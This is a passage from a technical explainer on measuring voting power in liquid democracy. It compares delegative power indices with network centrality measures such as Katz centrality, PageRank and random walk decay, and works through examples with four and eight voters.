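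This reading is oddly asymmetric, because a delegator can withhold their vote from a delegate who supports a proposal but cannot vote for a proposal that the delegate opposes. Each delegation therefore adds a condition for someone's support to count, so delegations can only turn winning groups into losing ones. If all sixteen possible groups of supporters among four voters are equally likely, a proposal that needs three votes passes with probability 5/16 when everyone votes directly, 4/16 in the star and 2/16 in the chain.

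The asymmetry is reasonable for party factions, which can walk out and take their supporters with them but cannot speak for the leader. It suits LiquidFeedback much less well, because the delegative game includes a delegator's power to take votes away from the endpoint but not the power to cast them. In LiquidFeedback, voter 3 in the chain can pass a proposal alone by voting directly, while in the game even voters 1, 2 and 3 together cannot pass it.

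### Treating the delegations as unknown

*Measuring a Priori Voting Power in Liquid Democracy* (2023), the conference version of Colley and colleagues' paper, starts from a network of permitted delegations, in which voters may be allowed to delegate to anyone or only to proxies on a list.

Each voter then independently delegates with probability *p*, choosing each permitted delegate with equal probability. Otherwise the voter votes directly, for or against with equal probability. A delegator's vote follows the path of delegations to whoever votes directly. If the path leads into a cycle, the vote counts as an abstention. The proposal passes if the votes in favour exceed a set fraction of the votes that are not abstentions.

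To find out whether voter *i* is critical, keep everyone else's choices as they are and replace *i*'s choice with a direct vote, first in favour and then against. Anyone whose delegation leads to *i* follows along. If the result changes, *i* is critical. The measure is

$$M_i = \sum_{D} P(D)\,\frac{W(D_i^{+}) - W(D_i^{-})}{2}$$

Here *D* is one combination of everybody's choices and *P*(*D*) is its probability. *W* is 1 if the proposal passes and −1 if it fails, and the plus and minus signs mark the versions of *D* in which *i* votes for and against the proposal. Each term is *P*(*D*) if *i* is critical and zero if not, so the sum is the probability that *i* is critical.

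Three voters with one vote each are enough to show how it works. Each may delegate to either of the others, and a majority of the votes cast decides. A voter is critical in these cases:

- Both of the others vote directly and disagree, with probability (1 − *p*)²/2.
- At least one of the others delegates to the voter, who then holds a majority, with probability *p* − *p*²/4.
- The other two delegate to each other and so abstain, with probability *p*²/4.

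These add up to (1 + *p*²)/2. If nobody delegates, *p* is 0 and the measure is 1/2, the ordinary Banzhaf measure for three equal voters. The two measures agree in general when *p* is 0, because each voter then votes independently and is equally likely to vote either way, as Banzhaf's count assumes.

As *p* increases, the voter's measure rises towards 1. Colley and colleagues suspect that this always happens when voters have equal weights, but they have not proved it.

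The rules of a vote do not determine the value of *p*. Colley and colleagues also consider treating every combination of choices as equally likely, which would fix *p*. A voter with two permitted delegates would then have four options, two of them delegations, and would delegate half the time. A voter with twelve permitted delegates would delegate 12 times out of 14, only because there are more names on the list. Leaving *p* free avoids this, but it adds a guess about behaviour to a measure meant to depend only on the rules.

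### Thirteen voters

The paper's main example has 13 voters. One starts with three votes, two start with two each, and the other ten start with one each. A proposal needs more than half of the votes cast. On a complete network, where anyone may delegate to anyone, the measure takes the following values.

| Votes the voter starts with | *p* = 0 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.511 | 0.424 | 0.696 |
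| 2 | 0.306 | 0.308 | 0.638 |
| 1 | 0.148 | 0.212 | 0.568 |
| Gap between strongest and weakest | 0.363 | 0.212 | 0.128 |

The gap shrinks because a voter's own votes matter less as more votes are delegated, and every voter is equally likely to receive delegated votes. The gaps given in the text of an earlier preprint (0.438, 0.266 and 0.103) do not match its table. The strongest voter loses power when *p* rises from 0 to 0.5, while the ten weakest gain.

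The scores also rise overall. Their sum is the average number of voters who could change the result by voting directly, which is about 2.6 of the 13 when nobody delegates and 7.7 when *p* is 0.9. When most people delegate, only a few cast ballots, and a delegator who decided to vote would often cast many other people's votes too.

The shrinking gap doesn't show that liquid democracy spreads power evenly. The scores are averages over all the delegation graphs that might arise, and in any given graph one person may hold most of the votes. The model also assumes that people choose at random, whereas real delegations, such as those in DAOs, tend to concentrate on a few delegates.

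The second table restricts who may receive votes. Three voters, with three, two and one votes, are proxies and always vote directly. The other ten may vote or delegate to one of the proxies.

| Voter | Votes at the start | *p* = 0 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy a | 3 | 0.511 | 0.552 | 0.542 |
| Proxy b | 2 | 0.306 | 0.395 | 0.438 |
| Proxy c | 1 | 0.148 | 0.303 | 0.390 |
| Non-proxy d | 2 | 0.306 | 0.206 | 0.138 |
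| Each of the other nine | 1 | 0.148 | 0.098 | 0.065 |

In this example, the gap in power between the strongest and the weakest voter grows from 0.363 to 0.454 and then 0.477. The proxies become more equal in power, but the gap between them and the other voters widens. Proxy c starts with half as many votes as d, yet has nearly three times d's power when *p* is 0.9. The right to receive delegations is worth more than a second vote here, and the measure can show this before anyone has delegated, whereas a measure based on an existing delegation graph cannot.

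### The chain and the star before anyone delegates

Both measures can apply to the four-voter networks if the arrows show the only permitted delegations. Suppose voters who are allowed to delegate do so half the time and a proposal still needs three votes. Voter 4 always votes directly.

| Voter | Chain: delegative Banzhaf measure | Chain: Colley and colleagues' measure | Star: delegative Banzhaf measure | Star: Colley and colleagues' measure |
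|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.219 | 0.250 | 0.219 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.469 | 0.250 | 0.219 |
| 3 | 0.250 | 0.594 | 0.250 | 0.219 |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.516 | 0.500 | 0.828 |

Both measures give the centre of the star far more power than the end of the chain, but they differ on voter 1 in the chain. In the delegative game, voter 1 has no power, because the others have enough votes whenever voter 1's vote can count. In Colley and colleagues' model, voter 1 can vote directly without anyone else's cooperation, and so has the same power in the chain as in the star.

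The other disagreement is about who is strongest in the chain. Colley and colleagues' measure ranks voter 3 above voter 4 for every *p* between 0 and 1. If voters 1 and 2 delegate, voter 3 can cast three votes whatever voter 4 does, but voter 4 receives those votes only if voter 3 also delegates. Zhang and Grossi made a similar point about delegators who pass on other people's votes, but their measure gives voters 2, 3 and 4 the same score.

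Voter 3's high score measures what voter 3 could achieve by voting directly. The calculation treats voter 3 as voting directly every time, including the half of cases in which voter 3 would have delegated, so the score doesn't measure how often voter 3 actually decides anything.

The delegative Banzhaf measure is calculated from the current delegation graph, so its scores change whenever someone adds or withdraws a delegation. A member could use it to see that their delegate currently depends heavily on one intermediary. Colley and colleagues' scores depend only on the permitted network, the voters' starting weights, the quota and *p*, so they stay the same when delegations change. An organisation could use them to help choose between open delegation and a fixed list of proxies, but not to detect that one delegate had collected half the votes since last month.

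Grossi, Nitsche and colleagues say the delegative Banzhaf measure captures some intuitive features of power in liquid democracy, but they decided against it because it takes a lot of computation. Colley and colleagues' measure has the same problem. Grossi had helped to devise the delegative game, but the measure he and his co-authors propose instead has no quota and no winning groups.

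## Influence as the votes that can reach a person

Network scientists can measure influence without a quota by adding up the votes that could reach a person along the arrows of a delegation graph. This measure counts votes even when they don't change a result, which makes sense on a platform like LiquidFeedback. Grossi and Nitsche point out that delegated weight there also counts when members support a proposal, back an argument or help to moderate a discussion. A member with forty votes behind them gives an argument more weight than a member with thirty, even if neither could decide the final ballot.

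The platform also cannot know how members will divide on future issues, but it does know who delegates to whom.

A member's nominal weight is the number of people who delegate to them, directly or through others. It counts a direct delegator the same as someone ten steps away, whereas network measures give the more distant delegator less weight. *Generic Damping Functions for Propagating Importance in Link-Based Ranking* (Baeza-Yates, Boldi and Castillo) applies the same principle to web pages, treating a direct link as a stronger endorsement than a link through other pages.

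### Katz centrality

*Viscous Democracy for Social Networks* (Boldi, Bonchi and colleagues, 2011) traces the idea of scoring people by the scores of their supporters to John Seeley, who in 1949 ranked children by adding up the ranks of the children who liked them. T. H. Wei ranked football teams in a similar way in 1952. Katz's index of 1953 added a discount that grows with each step in the chain of supporters.

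In a delegation graph, a walk is any route along the arrows, including a route of no steps. The discount is the damping factor α, a number between 0 and 1. The Katz centrality of voter *v* is

$$K_v = \sum_{\text{walks } w \text{ ending at } v} \alpha^{\text{length}(w)}$$

The voter's own vote, a walk of no steps, adds 1. Each direct delegator adds α, each person two steps away adds α², and so on.

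The same score also follows from a rule that looks only one step back:

$$K_v = 1 + \alpha \sum_{u \to v} K_u$$

A voter's score is their own vote plus α times the sum of their direct delegators' scores. The two formulas agree because every walk to *v* with at least one step ends with a step from some direct delegator *u*. Removing that step leaves a walk to *u*, and adding it back multiplies the walk's value by α.

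For a whole network, let *A* be a table with a 1 in row *v* and column *u* if *u* delegates to *v*, and 0 elsewhere. If **k** is the list of scores and **1** is a list of ones, the one-step rule becomes **k** = **1** + α*A***k**, and solving for **k** gives

$$\mathbf{k} = (I - \alpha A)^{-1}\mathbf{1} = (I + \alpha A + \alpha^2 A^2 + \cdots)\,\mathbf{1}$$

Here *I* is the identity matrix, and the entries of *A*ᵗ count the walks of *t* steps between each pair of voters. For the four-voter chain with α = 0.5, the inverse is

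$$(I - 0.5A)^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.25 & 0.5 & 1 & 0 \\ 0.125 & 0.25 & 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each row belongs to a voter who receives votes and each column to a voter who sends one. In the bottom row, voter 4 gets credit for an eighth of voter 1's vote, a quarter of voter 2's, half of voter 3's and all of their own. The row sums are the Katz scores.

In some networks the number of walks grows so quickly with length that the sum is infinite. *An Axiom System for Feedback Centralities* (Wąs and Skibski, 2021) prevents this by requiring α to be smaller than 1/λ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of *A* and measures how fast the number of walks grows. If nobody has more than one delegate, the walks cannot multiply, and any α below 1 is small enough.

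### PageRank and random walk decay

PageRank, which Google developed for its search engine, differs from Katz centrality in what happens when someone has several outgoing arrows. Wąs and Skibski explain the difference with a substance that spreads through the network. Every voter starts with one unit, and at each step the amount shrinks by the factor α and moves along the arrows. Under Katz centrality, a full copy goes down every arrow. Under PageRank, the amount splits between the arrows, so the one-step rule becomes

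$$PR_v = 1 + \alpha \sum_{u \to v} \frac{PR_u}{\deg^+(u)}$$

where deg⁺(*u*) is the number of arrows leaving *u*. Suppose X names both Y and Z as delegates, and nobody else delegates. With α = 0.5, Katz centrality gives Y and Z 1.5 each, and PageRank gives them 1.25 each.

PageRank can also be described by a random walker who starts at a randomly chosen voter. At each step, the walker follows one of the outgoing arrows with probability α and otherwise stops. A voter's PageRank is the number of voters times the average number of visits the walker makes to that voter.

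Wąs, Rahwan and Skibski (2019), in *Random Walk Decay Centrality*, proposed counting only the walker's first visit to each voter. The score is then the probability that the walker ever reaches the voter, again multiplied by the number of voters:

$$RWD_v = \sum_{\substack{\text{walks } (u_1, \ldots, u_t, v) \\ \text{that reach } v \text{ only at the end}}} \frac{\alpha^t}{\deg^+(u_1) \cdots \deg^+(u_t)}$$

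It is also the PageRank that *v* would have if *v* had no outgoing arrows, because a walker who cannot leave *v* cannot come back. *Zoo of Centralities* (2025), an encyclopedia of such measures, suggests random walk decay for settings in which the first arrival matters most. Voting seems to be such a setting, since a vote that returns to the same person still counts only once.

In much of liquid democracy the three measures are identical. If each voter has at most one delegate, PageRank always divides by 1 and so equals Katz centrality. If there are also no cycles, a walker can never return to anyone, so every visit is a first visit and PageRank equals random walk decay. There is then a single route from each delegator to each person further along, and all three measures reduce to

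$$\text{score}(v) = 1 + \sum_{u} \alpha^{d(u,v)}$$

where the sum runs over everyone who delegates to *v*, directly or through others, and *d*(*u*, *v*) is the number of steps from *u* to *v*. Cycles set random walk decay apart from the other two measures, and voters with several delegates set Katz centrality apart.

### The chain and the star with a damping factor of one half

Neither of the four-voter networks has a cycle or a voter with two delegates, so one set of scores covers all three measures.

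| Network | Voter | Calculation | Score at α = 0.5 | Delegative Banzhaf measure (quota 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Chain | 2 | 1 + 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| Chain | 3 | 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 | 1.75 | 0.25 |
| Chain | 4 | 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 | 1.875 | 0.25 |
| Star | 1, 2 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Star | 4 | 1 + 3 × 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

Both measures give the centre of the star a much higher score than the end of the chain. They differ on the rest of the chain, where the delegative Banzhaf measure gives voters 2, 3 and 4 the same score and the network score rises with every step.

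The lowest possible network score is 1, because everyone has their own vote. The score therefore can't identify voters like Luxembourg, which have a vote but no chance of affecting the outcome.

A delegate can also score lower than the person who delegates to them. Suppose the centre of the star delegates to a fifth voter, who has no other supporters. The fifth voter scores 1 + 0.5 × 2.5 = 2.25, which is less than the centre's 2.5. A delegate with only one direct delegator scores lower than that delegator whenever the delegator's score is above 1/(1 − α), which is 2 when α is 0.5. Under Zhang and Grossi's measure, a delegate is always at least as powerful as each of their delegators. The network score makes sense if the centre often votes in person, since the fifth voter then gets no votes from the star.

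The value of α can change the ranking as well as the scores. A person with just two direct delegators scores 1 + 2α. At α = 0.5 this person is ahead of the end of the four-voter chain, by 2 to 1.875. At α = 0.9 the end of the chain is ahead, by about 3.44 to 2.8. The two are level when α is about 0.618. Boldi and colleagues show the same effect in a network of ten people, where a person with many direct supporters leads at α = 0.2 and another, who gains more from indirect supporters, leads at α = 0.9. So a platform that publishes such a ranking needs a reason for its choice of α.

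### Damping as a way to count votes

Researchers have used damped scores in liquid democracy both to decide how much each ballot counts and to measure influence in a system where every vote counts in full, and these two uses are easy to confuse.

The rule for counting votes came before the measure of influence. In *Voting in social networks*, Boldi, Bonchi and colleagues (2009) proposed a system in which people choose a delegate from among their direct contacts and a vote loses weight each time it is passed on. In 2011 they named it viscous democracy. They wanted to improve on votes like the one Facebook held on its terms of use in April 2009. Facebook had promised to honour the result if 30% of its roughly 200 million active users took part, but only about 600,000 did.

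Boldi and colleagues thought delegation would suit such a community better than direct voting, but doubted that online contacts deserve full trust. Even a voter who trusts their delegate completely may not trust the delegate's delegate, and doesn't know how far the vote will go. To limit this risk, damping reduces a vote's weight each time it is passed on. The system gives everyone a Katz score on the delegation graph. One way to use the scores is to count only the ballots of people who did not delegate, weighting each by its owner's score. If someone neither votes nor delegates, the system averages the results over all the contacts they could have chosen.

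When α is close to 0, delegated votes are worth almost nothing, and the result is close to a simple majority vote among those who voted directly. When α is close to 1, the system is close to ordinary liquid democracy. Boldi and colleagues call 1 − α the viscosity. *Optimizing Viscous Democracy* (Armstrong, Alouf-Heffetz and Talmon, 2024) uses "viscosity" for α itself, even though a higher α makes votes flow more freely.

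Viscous democracy can reverse the result of ordinary liquid democracy. Suppose a chain of five people ends with a voter who supports a proposal, and three other people delegate directly to a voter who opposes it. In ordinary liquid democracy the proposal passes by five votes to four. In viscous democracy with α = 0.5 it fails, by 1.9375 to 2.5.

Damping also treats voters unequally. The first person in the five-person chain adds a sixteenth of a vote by delegating but a whole vote by voting directly. Armstrong and colleagues accept that this departs from "one person, one vote" and may rule the system out wherever equality between voters is essential. They recommend it for tasks where the aim is to get the right answer, such as predicting a share price or running a collaborative investment fund, so they look for the value of α that makes the group most accurate. In their simulations, some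 damping often improves accuracy.

When damping is used only to measure influence, each ballot keeps its full value. In viscous democracy, a score of 2.5 for the centre of the star means that the centre's ballot counts as 2.5 votes. As a measure of influence, it means that the centre casts one, two, three or four whole votes, depending on who else votes, and 2.5 on average. This measure depends on an estimate of how people behave, which can be wrong, whereas the α in viscous democracy is a rule that the organisers choose and not an estimate of the voters' behaviour.

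### Expected voting weight

The score can be interpreted as an average because of a theorem that Grossi and colleagues proved in 2026. In their model, each voter may have one standing delegate. On any given issue, each voter who has a delegate relies on them with probability *p* and otherwise votes directly, independently of everyone else. An arrow is live on that issue if the voter relies on the delegate, and lapses if not. The expected voting weight of voter *v* is the average, over all possible combinations of live and lapsed arrows, of one plus the number of other voters whose votes can reach *v* along live arrows.

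The proof has four steps:

1. Write the weight as a sum. For each other voter *u*, let the quantity *X*ᵤ be 1 if *u*'s vote reaches *v* and 0 if it does not. The weight of *v* is then 1 plus the sum of all the *X*ᵤ.
2. Take the average of each part separately. The average of a sum is always the sum of the averages, even when the parts depend on each other, as they do here. (In the chain, voter 1's vote can reach voter 4 only if voter 2's does too.) The average of *X*ᵤ is the probability that *u*'s vote reaches *v*.
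3. Find that probability. There is only one route from *u* to *v*, because everyone has at most one delegate. If it has *d* steps, the vote arrives only if *u* and the *d* − 1 people in between all delegate, which has probability *p*ᵈ.
4. Add up the probabilities. The total is 1 plus the sum of *p*ᵈ over everyone who can reach *v*, which is the formula for random walk decay with α = *p*.

A vote moves like the random walker. At each person it either moves on, with probability *p*, or stops because that person casts it. Only first visits count, because a vote's route to *v* cannot already have passed through *v*. This is why the theorem still applies to random walk decay when the network has cycles, while PageRank gives a different answer.

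So α, which stands for trust in viscous democracy, now stands for the share of issues on which a person with a delegate doesn't vote directly. A platform can look up that share in its records.

The four-voter networks are small enough to check by hand. With *p* = 0.5, the eight combinations of choices by voters 1, 2 and 3 are equally likely.

| Votes that voter 4 casts | Combinations in the chain | Combinations in the star |
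|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 1.875 | 2.5 |

The averages are the network scores, and the table also contains voter 4's delegative Banzhaf measure. With a quota of three, voter 4 can pass a proposal alone in two of the eight combinations in the chain and four of the eight in the star, which gives 1/4 and 1/2. In a network with one endpoint, the groups that the other voters can form correspond exactly to the sets of people who might delegate on an issue. So for the endpoint, with *p* = 0.5, the network score is the average number of votes and the delegative Banzhaf measure is the chance that this number reaches the quota.

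Two people can have the same expected voting weight but very different chances of ending up far from it. Suppose Ann has five direct delegators, and Ben has one, to whom eight other people delegate. With *p* = 0.5, both have an expected voting weight of 3.5. Ann casts between two and five votes about 94% of the time. Ben casts only his own vote half the time, when his delegator votes directly, and otherwise casts six on average. The score doesn't show this difference, which might matter to members worried about sudden swings in power.

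### How much weight a long chain can deliver

If *p* is close to 1, almost nobody votes directly and the expected voting weight approaches the nominal weight. If *p* is close to 0, almost everyone votes directly and every score approaches 1. In between, the length of a chain matters less and less. A chain of ℓ delegators adds

$$p + p^2 + \cdots + p^{\ell} = \frac{p\,(1 - p^{\ell})}{1 - p}$$

to the score of the person at its end. However long the chain gets, this stays below *p*/(1 − *p*), which is 1 when *p* is 0.5. So with even odds of delegating, the person at the end of a single chain always scores less than 2. The centre of a star with *k* delegators scores 1 + *kp*, which has no upper limit.

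Grossi and Nitsche compare two people who each have 10,000 delegations. With even odds, the one at the end of a single chain can expect to cast about two votes, and the one with 10,000 direct delegators can expect to cast 5,001. Chance would rarely move the larger figure by more than 150 votes in either direction. Grossi and Nitsche use this calculation to argue against capping the length of chains.

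The limit is much higher when few people vote directly. It is 1/(1 − *p*), counting the person's own vote. Grossi and Nitsche tabulate it for several rates of direct voting.

| Chance that each person votes directly | Most votes a single chain can deliver on average |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1.25 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 20% | 5 |
| 10% | 10 |
| 5% | 20 |
| 1% | 100 |

They correctly remark that 100 votes would still be under 1% of the total in a system with more than 10,000 members. But real chains are probably short, and short chains lose few votes when turnout is low. If each person votes directly on 5% of issues, someone at the end of a chain of five delegators expects to cast about 5.3 votes, compared with 5.75 for someone with five direct delegators. A 50% chance of voting seems too high an assumption for many organisations, given the low turnout that Madhwal and colleagues found in DAOs. Onward delegation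 limits power in this model because some people vote directly, so the limit is weak where few do.

### Five conditions that single out random walk decay

Grossi and colleagues also defend the measure with a set of conditions, much as Zhang and Grossi did for the delegative Banzhaf measure. They prove that when everyone has at most one delegate, random walk decay is the only measure that meets all five:

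- **Endpoint reassignment:** if a delegator switches from one endpoint to another, the two endpoints' scores keep the same sum and nobody else's score changes.
- **Origin of endpoint power:** if an endpoint delegates to another endpoint who has no delegators, the new delegate gains a fixed fraction α of the first endpoint's score.
- **Power of the single user:** a voter who is alone in the network scores 1.
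- **Lack of self-impact:** a voter's score does not depend on whether or to whom they delegate.
- **Locality:** a voter's score does not depend on parts of the network that have no connection to them.

The proof breaks up the network around a voter until only isolated voters are left. If the voter has an outgoing arrow, lack of self-impact allows that arrow to be removed. A voter with a single delegator scores 1 plus α times that delegator's score, by the second condition. If there are several delegators, the proof adds an isolated voter, who scores 1, and moves one of the delegators to that voter.

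In the star, for example, let *x* be the centre's score. Adding the newcomer, who scores 1, brings the sum of the two scores to *x* + 1. Voter 3 then switches to the newcomer, leaving the centre with two delegators and the newcomer with one. The newcomer now scores 1 + α, and the same argument shows that the centre scores 1 + 2α. The switch does not change the sum, so *x* + 1 = (1 + 2α) + (1 + α), and *x* is 1 + 3α, or 2.5 when α is 0.5.

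Wąs and colleagues had already characterised random walk decay for networks in general, but they also had to assume that the score depends only on when and how often a random walker visits the voter. The 2026 characterisation does not need this condition, so its conditions refer only to voters and delegations.

Power indices fail several of these conditions. When one of A's delegators moved to C in the 5, 4, 1 example, B's Banzhaf measure doubled, although B's own support had not changed. The endpoint reassignment condition forbids this. The network scores satisfy it: if all the delegations are direct and α is 0.5, A falls from 3 to 2.5, C rises from 1 to 1.5, and B stays at 2.5. A voting theorist would answer that B's position did improve, because B could now win with C as well as with A.

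Locality raises the same issue, since a quota connects everyone in the organisation, even people with no delegations in common. The theorem should therefore persuade someone who already thinks influence is unrelated to winning, but it gives a voting theorist little reason to change their mind.

Whether lack of self-impact makes sense as a condition depends on the platform's rules. If members can suspend a delegation, a member who delegates can still cast every vote that reaches them, so it is reasonable for their score to stay the same. If delegating meant giving up the ballot, a member's score under this condition would include votes they could no longer cast.

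The conditions do not determine α either, because they require only that it be a fixed fraction. The reason for choosing a particular value has to come from the model in which people delegate with probability *p*.

### Votes held and votes cast

The expected voting weight is the number of votes a person would cast on average if they voted. It leaves out the chance that they won't vote, so it isn't a forecast of how many votes they will cast, and the scores add up to more than the number of voters. In the chain they sum to 6.125 and in the star to 5.5, although each network has only four votes.

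Multiplying each score by that person's chance of voting fixes this. In the technical appendix to their paper, Grossi and Nitsche assume that endpoints always vote and let every other voter have their own probability of voting. If voters 1, 2 and 3 in the chain each vote half the time and voter 4 always votes, they cast an average of 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and 1.875 votes respectively, for a total of four.

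Unequal turnout also changes the scores. The probability that a vote arrives is now the product of the individual chances of delegating along its route, instead of *p*ᵈ. Suppose voter 3 in the chain votes on 90% of issues.

| Voter | Chance of voting | Average votes cast when they vote | Average votes cast over all issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 50% | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 90% | 1.75 | 1.575 |
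| 4 | 100% | 1.175 | 1.175 |

Voter 3 now ranks above voter 4 on both counts, because voter 4 rarely receives anything. Grossi and colleagues note that expected voting weight still makes sense when people's chances differ, but that random walk decay would match it only with a separate damping factor for each person. A platform that applies one α to everyone will therefore overrate people whose delegators are very active and underrate people whose delegators hardly ever vote.

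Independence is a strong assumption. Grossi and Nitsche acknowledge that more people take part when the stakes are high, which means that voters tend to turn out, or stay away, together. Suppose that *p* is the same for everyone on a given issue but varies between issues, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The chance that a vote arrives from *d* steps away is then the average of *p*ᵈ, which is 1/(*d* + 1). In Straffin's models, the same change turns the Banzhaf measure into the Shapley-Shubik index, but it applies to opinions instead of turnout.

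The average chance of delegating is still one half, so the centre of the four-voter star still scores 2.5. But the end of the chain rises from 1.875 to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4, or about 2.08. Long chains also no longer have an upper limit of two votes. Someone at the end of a chain of 10,000 delegators would expect to cast about 9.8 votes instead of 2, and the figure would keep growing very slowly as the chain got longer. That is still a tiny fraction of the 5,001 votes that someone with 10,000 direct delegators would expect to cast.

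## One eight-voter network ranked by each measure

The network below has two endpoints, A and B, so it can show how the measures compare two rival delegates. The four-voter chain and star have only one endpoint each. Everyone starts with one vote, and a proposal needs five of the eight votes to pass.

```
a1 ──> a2 ──> a3 ──> a4 ──> A

b1 ──┐
     ├──> B
b2 ──┘
```

| Voter | Nominal weight | Banzhaf measure, endpoints only | Delegative Banzhaf measure | Delegative Shapley-Shubik value | Katz centrality (α = 0.5) |
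|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 22/128 ≈ 0.172 | 13/42 ≈ 0.310 | 1.9375 |
| a4 | 4 | 0 | 22/128 ≈ 0.172 | 13/42 ≈ 0.310 | 1.875 |
| a3 | 3 | 0 | 14/128 ≈ 0.109 | 23/210 ≈ 0.110 | 1.75 |
| a2 | 2 | 0 | 6/128 ≈ 0.047 | 3/70 ≈ 0.043 | 1.5 |
| a1 | 1 | 0 | 4/128 ≈ 0.031 | 1/30 ≈ 0.033 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 14/128 ≈ 0.109 | 23/210 ≈ 0.110 | 2 |
| b1 | 1 | 0 | 6/128 ≈ 0.047 | 3/70 ≈ 0.043 | 1 |
| b2 | 1 | 0 | 6/128 ≈ 0.047 | 3/70 ≈ 0.043 | 1 |

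Nobody has two delegates and there are no cycles, so PageRank, random walk decay and expected voting weight all equal Katz centrality here.

In the endpoint game, A's five votes are exactly the quota, so A is a dictator and B's three votes never affect the outcome. The delegative indices also rank A first, but tied with a4, and they rank B level with a3. Katz centrality ranks B first.

### Counting the groups that need A and B

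In the delegative game, a vote counts only if everyone on its path to the endpoint is in the group. The number of votes from A's side is therefore the number of consecutive members present, counting back from A itself. If a3 is missing, for example, A and a4 supply two votes whether or not a1 and a2 are present. On B's side, b1 and b2 count only if B is present.

The method D'Angelo and colleagues use to count swings in their own eight-voter example also works here. It fixes what one side supplies and then finds how the other side can make up the rest.

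| Votes from A's side | Ways to get them | Votes still needed | Ways to get them from B's side | Winning groups | Winning groups that need B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 or 0 | 24 | 4 or 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 32 | | | 22 | 14 |

A belongs to all 22 winning groups, since B's side has only three votes. So A can swing 22 of the 128 groups that the other seven voters can form. B can swing only 14, because the other eight winning groups contain the whole chain, which gives them five votes without B.

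The Shapley-Shubik value also depends on the size of each winning group. A's 22 groups consist of five with five members, ten with six, six with seven, and the group of all eight. A swing has a weight of 1/280, 1/168, 1/56 or 1/8 at those sizes, so A's value is

$$\frac{5}{280} + \frac{10}{168} + \frac{6}{56} + \frac{1}{8} = \frac{13}{42}$$

B has four swings in groups of five, seven in groups of six and three in groups of seven, which gives

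$$\frac{4}{280} + \frac{7}{168} + \frac{3}{56} = \frac{23}{210}$$

If all eight people voted directly, each would have a Banzhaf measure of 35/128 and a Shapley-Shubik value of 1/8. With the delegations, A's Banzhaf measure falls to 22/128, but A's Shapley-Shubik value more than doubles. The two indices move in opposite directions because the delegations make it harder to pass anything in this game. Only 22 of the 256 possible groups win, compared with 93 if nobody delegates. A is therefore decisive less often but has a much larger share of the power that remains.

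### Ties and reversals

Voter a4 ties with A on both indices because no group can win without either of them. Without a4, the other voters have only four votes (A's and the three on B's side), and without A they have only three. A and a4 make the same difference to every group, and under one of Zhang and Grossi's conditions such voters get equal scores. A's Katz centrality is 0.0625 higher than a4's because A's chain has one more delegator, who is four steps from A. The gap is α⁴, so A ranks above a4 at every value of α.

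B and a3 also tie on the indices, but they aren't interchangeable. The group of A, a4, b1 and b2 wins if B joins but not if a3 does, while the group of A, a4, a1 and a2 wins if a3 joins but not if B does. Each happens to have 14 such groups. B scores higher on Katz centrality, 2 to 1.75, because it has two direct delegators and a3 has one direct and one indirect.

Voters a1 and b1 tie on Katz centrality for a simpler reason: nobody delegates to either of them. Grossi and colleagues require that a voter's score not depend on whom the voter delegates to, so being four steps from an endpoint costs a1 nothing. In the delegative game it does cost something. Voter a1 is decisive only when the other four members of the chain are present and B is absent, which happens in four groups (b1 and b2 may be in or out, since their votes don't count without B). Voter b1 is decisive in six:

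- In two groups, A, a4, a3 and B are present and a2 and b2 are not, so b1 brings the fifth vote. Voter a1 may be in or out.
- In four groups, A, a4, B and b2 are present and a3 is not. Voters a1 and a2 may each be in or out.

Had the chain been one step longer, with the same quota, the voter at its far end would have had no power at all.

The remaining question is who ranks first. Suppose each delegator relies on their delegate half the time, and A and B both vote.

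| Votes cast | Probability for A | Probability for B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 0 |
| 5 | 1/16 | 0 |
| Average | 1.9375 | 2 |

B casts more votes than A on about 44% of issues, A casts more on about 28%, and they cast the same number on the rest, though their averages are nearly equal. But A can pass a proposal alone on one issue in sixteen, when all four delegators stay out of the vote, and B never can. B is probably the one to look at for whose argument has more people behind it on a typical issue, while A matters more to someone worried about a single person deciding the outcome.

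The delegative indices and Katz centrality disagree less than it appears from the top of the table. They put only two of the 28 pairs of voters in opposite orders (B and A, and B and a4). Six other pairs tie on one kind of measure but not on the other.

### Why the two power indices agree

The Banzhaf and Shapley-Shubik indices always rank voters alike in a weighted voting game, but that result doesn't apply here, because no set of weights can reproduce this game. The groups {A, a4, a3, a2, a1} and {A, a4, B, b1, b2} both win. Swapping a3 and B between them gives {A, a4, B, a2, a1} and {A, a4, a3, b1, b2}, which both lose because each has only three votes that count. If every voter had a fixed weight, the swap would leave the groups' combined weight unchanged, so at least one of them would still reach the quota.

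The agreement comes from the sizes of the groups that each voter can swing.

| Voters | Swings in groups of 5 | Groups of 6 | Groups of 7 | Group of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, a4 | 5 | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| a3, B | 4 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| a2, b1, b2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| a1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Group sizes in the table include the voter. At every size, each voter has at least as many swings as the voter in the row below, so every index that weights swings by group size alone ranks that voter at least as high. *Power Index Rankings in Bicameral Legislatures and the US Legislative System* (Powers 2017) uses the same reasoning to show that a US senator outranks a representative on every such index. If the counts had crossed, with one voter ahead in small groups and another in large ones, two such indices could have ranked them differently.

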